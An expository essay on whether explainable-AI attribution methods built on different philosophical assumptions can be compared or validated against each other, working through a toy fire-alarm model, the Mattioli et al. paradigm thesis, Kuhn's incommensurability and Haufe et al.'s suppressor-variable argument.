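# Whether explainable AI methods built on incompatible assumptions can be compared or validated against one another

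## What explanation methods compute and why they can disagree

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to account for the outputs of models too complex for anyone to follow step by step. A neural network may have billions of learned numbers, and reading them does not show why it refused one loan application and approved another. An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) a number for its importance to one output.

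Such numbers can reveal faults that accuracy figures miss. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied partly on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was useful for classifying posts in that dataset but probably useless elsewhere.

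Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output, which the field calls the disagreement problem. Researchers still dispute whether the methods can be ranked or used to check one another. A neutral standard is hard to find because a benchmark for explanations already assumes some notion of what a good explanation is.

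### Two rankings of the same three features

Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2) + 0.3\,x_3 .$$

One can read the formula as a fire alarm's score. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are smoke detectors, and $x_3$ is a heat sensor; 1 means on and 0 means off. The bracket equals 1 if one or both smoke detectors are on, and the heat sensor adds 0.3. The score is 1.3 when everything is on, at the input (1, 1, 1), and 0 when everything is off. The all-off input will serve as the baseline, the reference input in which each 0 stands for an absent feature. Which of the three features mattered most to the 1.3?

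One simple method takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient's magnitude to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class score. They reasoned that the weights of a linear model show each pixel's importance, and that the gradient gives the weights of the best linear approximation near the image. For the alarm, the gradient is $(1 - x_2,\ 1 - x_1,\ 0.3)$, which is (0, 0, 0.3) at (1, 1, 1).

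Occlusion removes one feature at a time, puts the baseline value in its place and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to its baseline}).$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a grey square as the baseline and slid it across a photograph. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and, with a ball still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In the alarm example, switching off either smoke detector alone leaves the score at 1.3, and switching off the heat sensor lowers it to 1.0, so occlusion also gives (0, 0, 0.3).

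Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ for the number of features. The Shapley value averages what feature $i$ adds over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

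Here $N$ is the set of all features. Each smoke detector adds 1 if it arrives before the other and 0 if it arrives after. Each case covers half of the six possible orders, so each smoke detector receives 0.5. The heat sensor adds 0.3 whenever it arrives. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), so the heat sensor drops from first place to last.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions, together with a constant for the starting value, to sum to the output. Missingness requires absent features to receive zero attribution. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The proof assumes that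 "absent" has already been defined. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output conditional on the known features, while many implementations average over the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. The term "SHAP value" can therefore refer to different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions are guaranteed to be equal only when the features are independent.

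Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Each smoke detector's gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the inputs move from all-off to all-on, so it averages 0.5 and the method again returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). These attributions satisfy completeness, which means they sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, here 1.3. The gradient and occlusion results sum to 0.3, leaving 1.0 of that difference unattributed.

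The calculations are all correct, but they differ because the two smoke detectors are redundant. The gradient and occlusion vary one detector while holding the other on, so neither detector makes a difference. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also include cases where the other detector is off or only partly on, and in those cases each detector matters a good deal.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, sits between the two camps. It creates variants of the input with some features removed, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, whose coefficients become the explanation:

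$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The vector $z'$ records which features a variant $z$ keeps, and $G$ is the family of simple models allowed. The weight $\pi_x$ favours variants close to the original, with $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Suppose one uses all eight on/off variants of the alarm once each, Euclidean distance, an intercept and no penalty. Each removed feature then multiplies a variant's weight by $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, and the fitted coefficients are

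$$\left(\frac{q}{1+q},\ \frac{q}{1+q},\ 0.3\right).$$

LIME nearly reproduces the occlusion result in a narrow neighbourhood, where $q$ is close to 0, and the Shapley values in a very wide one, where $q$ approaches 1. The ranking flips at a width of about 1.09, so two people who run LIME on the same model can get different rankings if they choose different widths.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
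|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| LIME, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The last two rows match because the alarm's features interact only through a product, but the two methods need not agree in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where they differ. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients credits everything to $x_1$, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

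The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the first smoke detector is already on in the building's reference state, making the baseline (1, 0, 0). The output now rises by only 0.3, from 1.0 to 1.3, and both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients return (0, 0, 0.3), a result that their attributions under the previous baseline contradicted. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues propose an all-black baseline. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ in their formula then gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model depends on that part of the image being dark.

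### Explanations of different types

The methods described so far all return one number per input feature, so a reader can at least put their results side by side. Other explanation methods return different kinds of output.

Attention weights are the numbers a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, uses to mix information from different words. People often display them as a heat map over the text. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the actual one for which the model would have decided differently. Influence functions estimate how the output would have changed if each training example had been missing from training. Concept-based methods score how strongly an output depends on a concept that people have named, such as stripes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a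 large learned dictionary, and the explanation is the list of entries active on the input. Circuit analysis, a central technique of mechanistic interpretability, identifies a subnetwork that produces a behaviour.

A subnetwork and a list of training examples cannot agree or disagree the way two rows of the table can, but the methods that produce them may still be related. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for scoring features, training data and internal components share the same few techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. On their account, the methods differ mainly in what they score, so the procedures can be compared even though their outputs are different kinds of things.

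The alarm shows how changing the type of explanation can change its message. If the siren sounds whenever the score is above 1.2, the smallest on/off change that would have kept it silent is switching off the heat sensor. If it sounds above 0.5, the smallest such change is switching off both smoke detectors, and the explanation no longer includes the heat sensor. The attributions in the table are the same in both cases. Most real models also have many counterfactuals, which is one reason why Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, describe explanations as "almost never unique".

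### What an explanation explains, and what would make it right

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) uses terms from philosophy of science to separate what is to be explained (the explanandum) from what explains it (the explanans) and from the link between them. In the alarm example, the methods have different explananda, but they look like rivals because the explanans is always a list of three numbers. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide up the difference between the score of 1.3 and the baseline's 0. The gradient describes how the score responds to slight changes around the present input, and occlusion describes what would follow if a single sensor were off. Whether heat is in fact a sign of fire is another possible explanandum, but it lies outside the model and is separate from whether the alarm's formula gives weight to heat.

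The usual standard for an explanation of the model itself is faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the model's behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how right an explanation looks to people. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. For instance, a judge might read one alongside a prediction of reoffending and take it for the model's real reasoning.

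An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

Ordinary machine learning compares a model's outputs with known correct answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Explanations of real models usually have no correct answers to compare against. People cannot write them by hand because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Testing an explanation against the model's behaviour is also difficult. One can delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and see whether the output drops, but it may drop only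 because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method.

We know the alarm's whole formula, but we cannot use it alone to choose between (0, 0, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), because "importance" has no definite value until someone specifies which inputs to compare and how to combine the results. The lack of an answer key is therefore not entirely due to ignorance about the model.

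### Comparing, validating and ranking

People debating explanation methods often confuse three different uses for them, and a method that succeeds at one may not succeed at the others.

Comparing two methods means stating how their outputs relate. This is easy for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The gradient is the slope at the end of the path from the baseline, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path. This difference accounts exactly for the gap between 0 and 0.5.

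Validating one method against another requires more than comparing their outputs, because one method's output must be evidence that the other is correct. An exact comparison does not provide that evidence. The Shapley value of 0.5 does not show that the gradient's value of 0 is wrong. Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5, but this does not confirm the Shapley value, since the algebra of products makes the two match here whether or not 0.5 is a good measure of importance.

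Ranking both on one metric is the easiest of the three to carry out. A faithfulness metric is a formula that scores an explanation, usually by changing inputs and observing the model's output, and it can score any list of attributions. The meaning of the score is in doubt, because a metric that removes features one at a time uses the same assumption as occlusion about how features should be removed.

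Researchers have defended five answers to these questions. Mattioli and colleagues hold that methods built on different assumptions about whether explanations exist, and how anyone can know them, belong to different paradigms, and that comparing or validating them across paradigms "may be difficult or meaningless". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want researchers to formally define a correct explanation for a given use, then test methods against that definition. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error, which suggests that conflicting methods answer different questions. Freiesleben and König judge methods by their purpose, so the best method for auditing a model need not be the best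 for telling an applicant how to get a loan. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) argues that if methods with the same goal and different weaknesses give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

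## The view that methods from different paradigms cannot validate each other

In an October 2025 paper, Mattioli and colleagues make the most direct case that explanation methods cannot check one another. Before discussing benchmarks, they ask whether a model's output has an explanation at all and, if so, how much of it anyone can know. Anyone who designs an explanation method assumes answers to both questions, often without stating them. Mattioli and colleagues argue that if two methods assume opposite answers, a test that suits one may be irrelevant to the other.

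### Two questions and four paradigms

Whether explanations exist is a question of ontology, the study of what there is. A realist holds that there is a fact about why a model gave a particular output, whether or not anyone finds it. An idealist holds that explanations exist only in human minds. A relativist recognises only relations, such as the difference between one output and another, and denies that an output has an explanation on its own.

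Positions in epistemology, the study of knowledge, differ on how far people can know an explanation. Positivists think people can learn the whole explanation by observation and inference. Structuralists think people can see it only from a particular standpoint, such as that of a scientific field. Constructivists think people build explanations and judge them by how well they fit human understanding. Relationists think people can know an explanation only through its relations to other explanations.

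The answers tend to go together, because people don't try to fully discover something they think does not exist. Mattioli and colleagues find four main combinations and call them paradigms, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

| Paradigm | Do explanations exist? | How far can people know them? | Signs in a method's original paper | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | Yes | Completely | The definition of an explanation is complete, the method follows directly from it, and the argument for the method does not rest on results | Gradients, SmoothGrad, influence functions |
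| Contemporary realist | Yes | From a standpoint | The description is partial, the method serves a particular task, and the evaluation uses a task | LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals |
| Interpretive | Only in human minds | By constructing them | Human expectations define the explanation, the method imitates human reasoning, and people judge the result | LRP, HINT, ProtoPNet |
| Postmodern | Only as relations | By comparison | The paper does not try to explain a single decision, the method compares inputs or models, and the test is whether the result helps people change something | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, red-teaming |

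SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight an image network's internal feature maps, producing a heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. HINT trains a model to attend to the image regions that people have marked as important. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing patches of it with typical patches learned in training. DeepLIFT scores features by comparing the network's behaviour on the input with its behaviour on a reference input. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails.

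Mattioli and colleagues assign each method to a paradigm by reading the paper that introduced it and examining its framing of the problem, its way of building the explanation and its argument for the result. In the LIME paper, for example, an explanation is a local approximation by a simpler model. That is a deliberately limited view of something real, so LIME counts as contemporary realist. They accept that the boundaries blur and that one paper can mix paradigms, and in those cases they classify the method by the paper's main assumption.

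### One technique in four paradigms

Their best evidence is a set of four methods that all work by sending gradients, or something close to gradients, backwards through the network.

| Method | View of explanations | Grounds offered for the method | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | An explanation exists | The chain rule of calculus delivers it | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | An explanation exists | The heat map locates the object | Contemporary realist |
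| LRP | An explanation is whatever adds up to the model's output | The heat maps look right | Interpretive |
| Integrated Gradients | A single input has no explanation except relative to a reference point | Argument from desirable properties | Postmodern |

Mattioli and colleagues argue that small technical changes have moved the four methods into different philosophical paradigms, although the methods appear to compete because they all produce a heat map over the same image.

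The danger they have in mind is real, and the original papers contain good examples of it. The Grad-CAM paper supported its method by checking whether the heat maps fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Sundararajan and colleagues report that on a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, and they point out that an object's surroundings may contribute to a prediction. The box test would count this against Integrated Gradients even if the network had relied on the leaf.

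Sundararajan and colleagues' own standards are no more neutral. One of their axioms, Sensitivity, concerns an input and a baseline that differ in a single feature. If the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails on

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output has changed by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a defect. The gradient method makes no mention of a baseline, however, and the slope at 2 really is 0. The gradient is at fault only if one already agrees that an attribution should account for the change from a baseline.

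Mattioli and colleagues think much of the criticism of explainable AI rests on this kind of mistake. In their view, critics who call the methods unreliable or useless have assumed that all the methods belong to one paradigm. Mattioli and colleagues advise each field to look for methods that share its assumptions. Medical research, for example, studies a reality outside the human mind, so it should use methods developed or justified on realist grounds. The fact that people find a heat map convincing gives a doctor no reason to think the network based its output on the tumour.

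### The DeepLIFT argument

Mattioli and colleagues work through one case of a clash between paradigms:

1. DeepLIFT accounts for the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input.
2. It therefore does not explain a single input taken alone. This makes it relativist about what exists and relationist about what people can know, and so postmodern.
3. Scientific research assumes that a model's output on a single input does have an explanation, even if scientists see it only from their own standpoint.
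4. A scientist who uses DeepLIFT, or tries to validate it scientifically, thus combines two incompatible assumptions about explanations. Mattioli and colleagues call the result an inter-paradigm contradiction.

People often set the reference to all zeros, which makes it easy to forget that there is one. Mattioli and colleagues argue that fixing the reference changes nothing unless the choice is based on the model's training or inference, its usefulness, or human interpretation.

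The second step is weak. People can use a method that explains only differences without denying that anything else exists. A drug trial measures an effect relative to a placebo, but this does not make the researchers relativists about disease. Mattioli and colleagues themselves reason this way about counterfactual explanations, which also depend on a second input. They class these as realist because the explanation still concerns the original input, and a defender of DeepLIFT could say the same.

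The exception that Mattioli and colleagues make for well-chosen references also weakens the case against validation across paradigms. DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP, applies DeepLIFT with references from the training data, and they class it as realist because the data determine the reference. A user can therefore move DeepLIFT from the postmodern paradigm to the realist one by changing where the reference comes from. Since this only requires changing a setting, the boundary between the two paradigms is unlikely to prevent validation.

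Integrated Gradients may cross it too. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the network's score is close to zero, so that one can ignore the baseline and read the attributions as dividing up the output itself. Since the network's score guides that choice, the baseline arguably comes from the model's inference, one of the permitted sources. The choice of baseline still matters, because many images score near zero for "dog" and each may give different attributions. But SHAP values also change with the data that stand in for missing features, and Mattioli and colleagues still call SHAP realist.

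Some of the evidence for the postmodern label is also mistaken. Mattioli and colleagues quote the aim "to understand the input-output behavior of the deep network" as a sign that Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, had set explanations aside. In the original paper, the phrase describes five earlier papers. Two of those introduced the gradient method and its variant, guided backpropagation, both of which Mattioli and colleagues class as logical positivist.

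### What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant by incommensurability

Mattioli and colleagues present their result as a case of Kuhn's incommensurability. The word comes from geometry, where it means having no common measure. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but one can still calculate the ratio of the diagonal to the side, about 1.414, to any precision. *Truth and Historicism in Kuhn* (2023) quotes Kuhn's own conclusion that "lack of a common measure does not make comparison impossible."

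Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both applied the word to scientific theories in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn wrote that both wanted to show how the meanings of terms such as "mass" or "element" often changed with the theory. They claimed that when this happened, nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. For example, "planet" included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the reverse in Copernicus's. Kuhn originally also included changes in the problems scientists think worth solving and in the standards for a solution. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, but later physicists stopped asking for such an explanation.

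Feyerabend's version was narrower but more drastic. He applied it only to very general theories, and held that no prediction from one could logically agree or conflict with a prediction from its rival. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian might both say "the ball fell down". The Aristotelian would mean that the ball's impetus had pushed it towards its natural place, and the Newtonian that gravity had pulled it towards the earth's centre. Even so, Feyerabend thought that experiments could decide between such theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The theory that heat is molecular motion predicted that this jittering would be random, and the older thermodynamics could not explain it.

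Readers took both men to mean that rival theories cannot be compared, and both objected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories, which are incommensurable in Kuhn's sense, though anyone can check which better predicts where Mars will be. Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* describes how Kuhn gradually limited the thesis and by 1982 claimed only that a handful of terms resist translation after a change of paradigm.

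In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn also lists five standards that rival camps share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (the power to lead to new findings). Scientists can agree on all five and still disagree about which theory to choose, because the standards are imprecise and can conflict. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, better explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Each theory was therefore more accurate in a different area, and chemists had to decide which area mattered more. Kuhn was describing reasoned disagreement, and he objected strongly to critics who thought he had reduced science to "mob psychology".

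### How much of the claim survives

Philosophers now distinguish two parts of Kuhn's idea of incommensurability. Taxonomic incommensurability means that two sets of concepts cannot be translated into each other. Methodological incommensurability means that there are no neutral standards for deciding which theory is better.

The taxonomic kind hardly applies to feature attribution, because the methods share a vocabulary. Each takes a function and an input and returns numbers, and anyone who knows calculus can define one method in terms that a user of another will understand. Sundararajan and colleagues give an exact translation between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, although one method is postmodern and the other realist. Both add up changes in the output along paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, while Shapley values average over every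 path that switches features one at a time.

Methodological incommensurability fits the field better, because researchers disagree about whether an explanation should match human expectations and whether it should depend on a baseline or on the network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs on every input receive the same attributions, a condition that DeepLIFT and LRP violate. A researcher who wants to know how a network computes its answer could reasonably reject that condition, since two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways. On Kuhn's account, however, researchers can still argue about which standards to use, and their disagreement does not make comparison meaningless.

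Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use Kuhn's list and criteria from three other philosophical accounts to choose between explanations in mechanistic interpretability. They start from a case in which two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. They give each criterion a formula. For example, they define the accuracy of an explanation $E$ as the probability it gives to data already in hand, $P(x_T \mid E)$, and its fruitfulness as the probability it gives to later data, $P(x_I \mid E)$. They then assess four families of methods and find compact proofs the most promising. These use an explanation to shorten a formal proof about the model's performance.

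Ayonrinde and Jaburi's work also shows the limits of shared standards. They describe three measures of simplicity (the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation) and note that these may rank explanations differently. Kuhn made the same point about Copernicus, whose system was simpler in broad outline but no easier to calculate with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit only explanations that refer to real entities in the model, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. A researcher who accepts these requirements is already a realist, so the framework is more useful for settling disputes within a paradigm than between paradigms.

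Even full agreement on the standards might not produce one ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule meeting a few reasonable conditions can always combine voters' rankings into one group ranking. As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* recounts, the philosopher Samir Okasha treated Kuhn's values as the voters and concluded that they cannot determine an overall choice of theory at all. The paper answers Okasha by appealing to the subjective judgement that Kuhn allowed for. If Okasha is right, the problem affects any attempt to rank explanation methods on several criteria, whether or not the methods share a paradigm.

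The paradigm labels are harder to defend, because they reflect how a method's inventors argued for it, which often doesn't match what the method computes. The labels also don't determine whether two methods agree. In the fire-alarm model, Integrated Gradients, which is classed as postmodern, gives the same attributions as Shapley values, which are classed as realist. LIME is also classed as realist, yet it and Shapley values can rank the alarm's sensors in opposite orders.

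The labels also separate similar methods. Mattioli and colleagues call LRP idealist partly because its designers simply declare that an explanation is a set of terms adding up to the prediction. They put SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in other paradigms, although these methods have much the same requirement.

Methods that trace an output to the training data provide the clearest counterexample. Mattioli and colleagues class influence functions as logical positivist and leave-one-out retraining as contemporary realist. Leave-one-out retraining removes an example, trains the model again and measures the change that influence functions only estimate, so it is an obvious check on them. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and results can vary between training runs, but these practical difficulties are unrelated to whether explanations exist.

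Mattioli and colleagues concede much of this. They say that later work may justify a method in a paradigm other than its original one, and that their classification might need to change over time. They cite studies that tested explanations for use in a scientific field, and suggest that researchers could do the same for LRP despite its interpretive origins. They also accept that user studies could evaluate methods from all four paradigms, though such studies would measure how well explanations fit human expectations, which may differ from how the model works. After these concessions, their thesis allows validation across paradigms, but only with a new argument, since the original justification does not carry over.

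They could still reply that identical numbers can make different claims. Feyerabend held that two theories can attach different meanings to the same measurement. For example, both methods give the alarm's first smoke detector 0.5. One person may mean that the detector accounts for 0.5 of the rise from the all-off state, while another may mean that it was responsible for 0.5 of the score on this occasion, whatever the starting point. The calculation supports only the first claim, because the attribution falls to zero if the detector is already on in the baseline. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would not make the second claim correct.

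This reply is good and preserves the most useful part of the thesis. But Shapley values depend on a baseline as much as Integrated Gradients does, so someone could make either claim with either method. The claims differ in how people interpret the numbers, and anyone can explain that difference in ordinary language. The difference is a reason to be careful about what a test is supposed to support, but it doesn't justify keeping methods in separate paradigms.

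### Other ways of dividing the field

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) also uses the idea of paradigms but reaches different conclusions. It divides the field into an intrinsic paradigm, whose researchers believe that only models designed to be explained, such as decision trees, can be explained, and a post hoc paradigm, whose researchers believe that a finished black-box model can be explained too, even if doing so is hard. The paper calls the two frameworks incompatible and says that both have disappointed. Critics had shown that attention weights, once a favourite of the intrinsic camp, do not reliably show which words matter, and researchers kept finding faithfulness problems in post hoc importance scores.

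This division groups methods differently from the later one. All four gradient methods in the table above are post hoc, so they fall into the same group. LRP and ProtoPNet share the interpretive paradigm in Mattioli and colleagues' scheme but are separated here, because ProtoPNet's explanation is built into the model.

Madsen and colleagues also drew nearly the opposite lesson about testing, that competing paradigms make a common test more necessary. They pointed to three emerging paradigms: training a model so that a given explanation method becomes faithful, training it so that faithfulness is easy to measure, and having the model explain itself. They had the least confidence in self-explanation, because models learn to write convincing explanations from people who cannot see how the models work. To guard against false promises from any paradigm, they wanted a specific and measurable definition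 of faithfulness for each category of explanation, such as importance scores or counterfactuals, and every method in a category would be held to the same standard.

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) take the more radical view that an interpretation emerges from the model, the tool, the person and the setting together, and that a different combination can legitimately produce a different interpretation. They draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who argues that observers and their instruments help to produce what they observe. Most research on explainable AI, they say, wrongly assumes that meaning already exists inside the model and that the right tool will reveal it.

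One of their examples is a group of internal features that circuit researchers had labelled "Michael Jordan". Some of the features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan. Morreale and colleagues see this as people imposing a human category on the network. The example shows that the label fit those features poorly, but not that the features have no definite role in the computation. The evidence against the label itself came from measuring what the features respond to.

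Morreale and colleagues also use the word "incommensurability", following the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, but they mean a gap between human and machine abstractions. If that gap is real, it affects every method that tries to explain a network's workings in human terms, but it gives no reason to think that one method cannot check another.

Morreale and colleagues also interpret some of the same methods very differently from Mattioli and colleagues. Mattioli and colleagues class LRP as an explanation built to suit human minds, and counterfactuals as realist. Morreale and colleagues treat LRP as an attempt to uncover relevance that already exists in the model, and counterfactuals as a practice in which the person asking helps to create the explanation. They say that they are probing methods, not classifying them, so the two readings need not contradict each other outright. Still, the differences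 make it harder to believe that each method has one fixed set of assumptions that determines what can validate it.

Morreale and colleagues deny that explanations already exist in the model, but they still encourage people to compare methods. They write that candidate explanations "gain credibility where different methods repeatedly converge". Convergence usually counts as evidence because the methods are responding to something that was there beforehand, so it is hard to see what that credibility would consist of on their view. Their proposal is conceptual, illustrated by an imagined interface for a music generator, and they have not yet tested it with users.

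## The view that correctness must be defined formally before anything is compared

Haufe and colleagues argue in the April 2026 version of their paper that an explanation method may be hard to test because its designers never specified what a correct result would be, a simpler problem than a clash of paradigms. They write that researchers tend to start with an algorithm and then show that it gives useful-looking results on selected datasets. Without a separate definition of the right answer, the algorithm's output becomes the definition of importance, and no test can show it to be wrong. They cite LIME as an example because Ribeiro and colleagues did not define which features it should highlight.

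LIME minimises a precisely defined error, but the best local imitation of a model may not pick out the features that a doctor or an auditor wants to know about.

Haufe and colleagues would reverse the order of work, so that researchers first find out what users need to know, then state that need as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would check the method by proof and by testing it on data built to have a known right answer. They could check any method this way, whatever its designers believed about what an explanation is.

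### Two models that rely on an uninformative feature

Two small examples carry much of the argument. In the simpler one, Example B, the target $Y$ and the feature $X_2$ are independent, and the other feature is

$$X_1 = Y - X_2 .$$

One can think of $Y$ as the true temperature, $X_2$ as the number of degrees by which a thermometer reads low, and $X_1$ as the reading. The best model adds the error back:

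$$f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y .$$

The model predicts perfectly and gives both features a weight of 1. Yet $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$, since you can't infer whether the day is warm from knowing that a thermometer reads two degrees low. Statisticians call $X_2$ a suppressor variable because it has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. A good model may still use age to correct the blood pressure reading, because normal blood pressure depends on age.

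In Example A the cancellation is only partial. The target is a class, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2 ,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Scaled to length 1, the weights of the best linear classifier are

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \left(1 + \left(\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\right)^2\right)^{-1/2}.$$

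With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$. The uninformative feature, $X_2$, gets the slightly larger weight in absolute terms, even though it predicts no better than chance on its own. Subtracting the right multiple of $X_2$ cuts the noise variance in $X_1$ from 0.8 to about 0.29, which raises accuracy from 87% with $X_1$ alone to 97% with both features.

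### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a condition that would rule out credit for suppressors. An attribution method $e$ has the statistical association property if

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y ,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not statistically independent of". If such a method gives feature $j$ a score that differs significantly from zero, the feature must carry some information about the target on its own. The condition runs in one direction only, so a useless method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues accordingly call it necessary but not sufficient.

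Most popular methods fail, and the two examples make it fairly easy to see why.

| Method | Why the suppressor gets credit |
|---|---|
| Gradient, LRP and its relative deep Taylor decomposition | On a linear model, the scores reduce to the weights |
| Integrated Gradients, common versions of SHAP | On a linear model, each score is a weight times the feature's distance from a baseline or average |
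| LIME | The simple model it fits recovers the weights |
| Counterfactuals | The nearest input that gets a different decision differs in both features |
| Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies | The output changes with the suppressor's value |
| Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the rise in error | A shuffled suppressor no longer cancels the noise |

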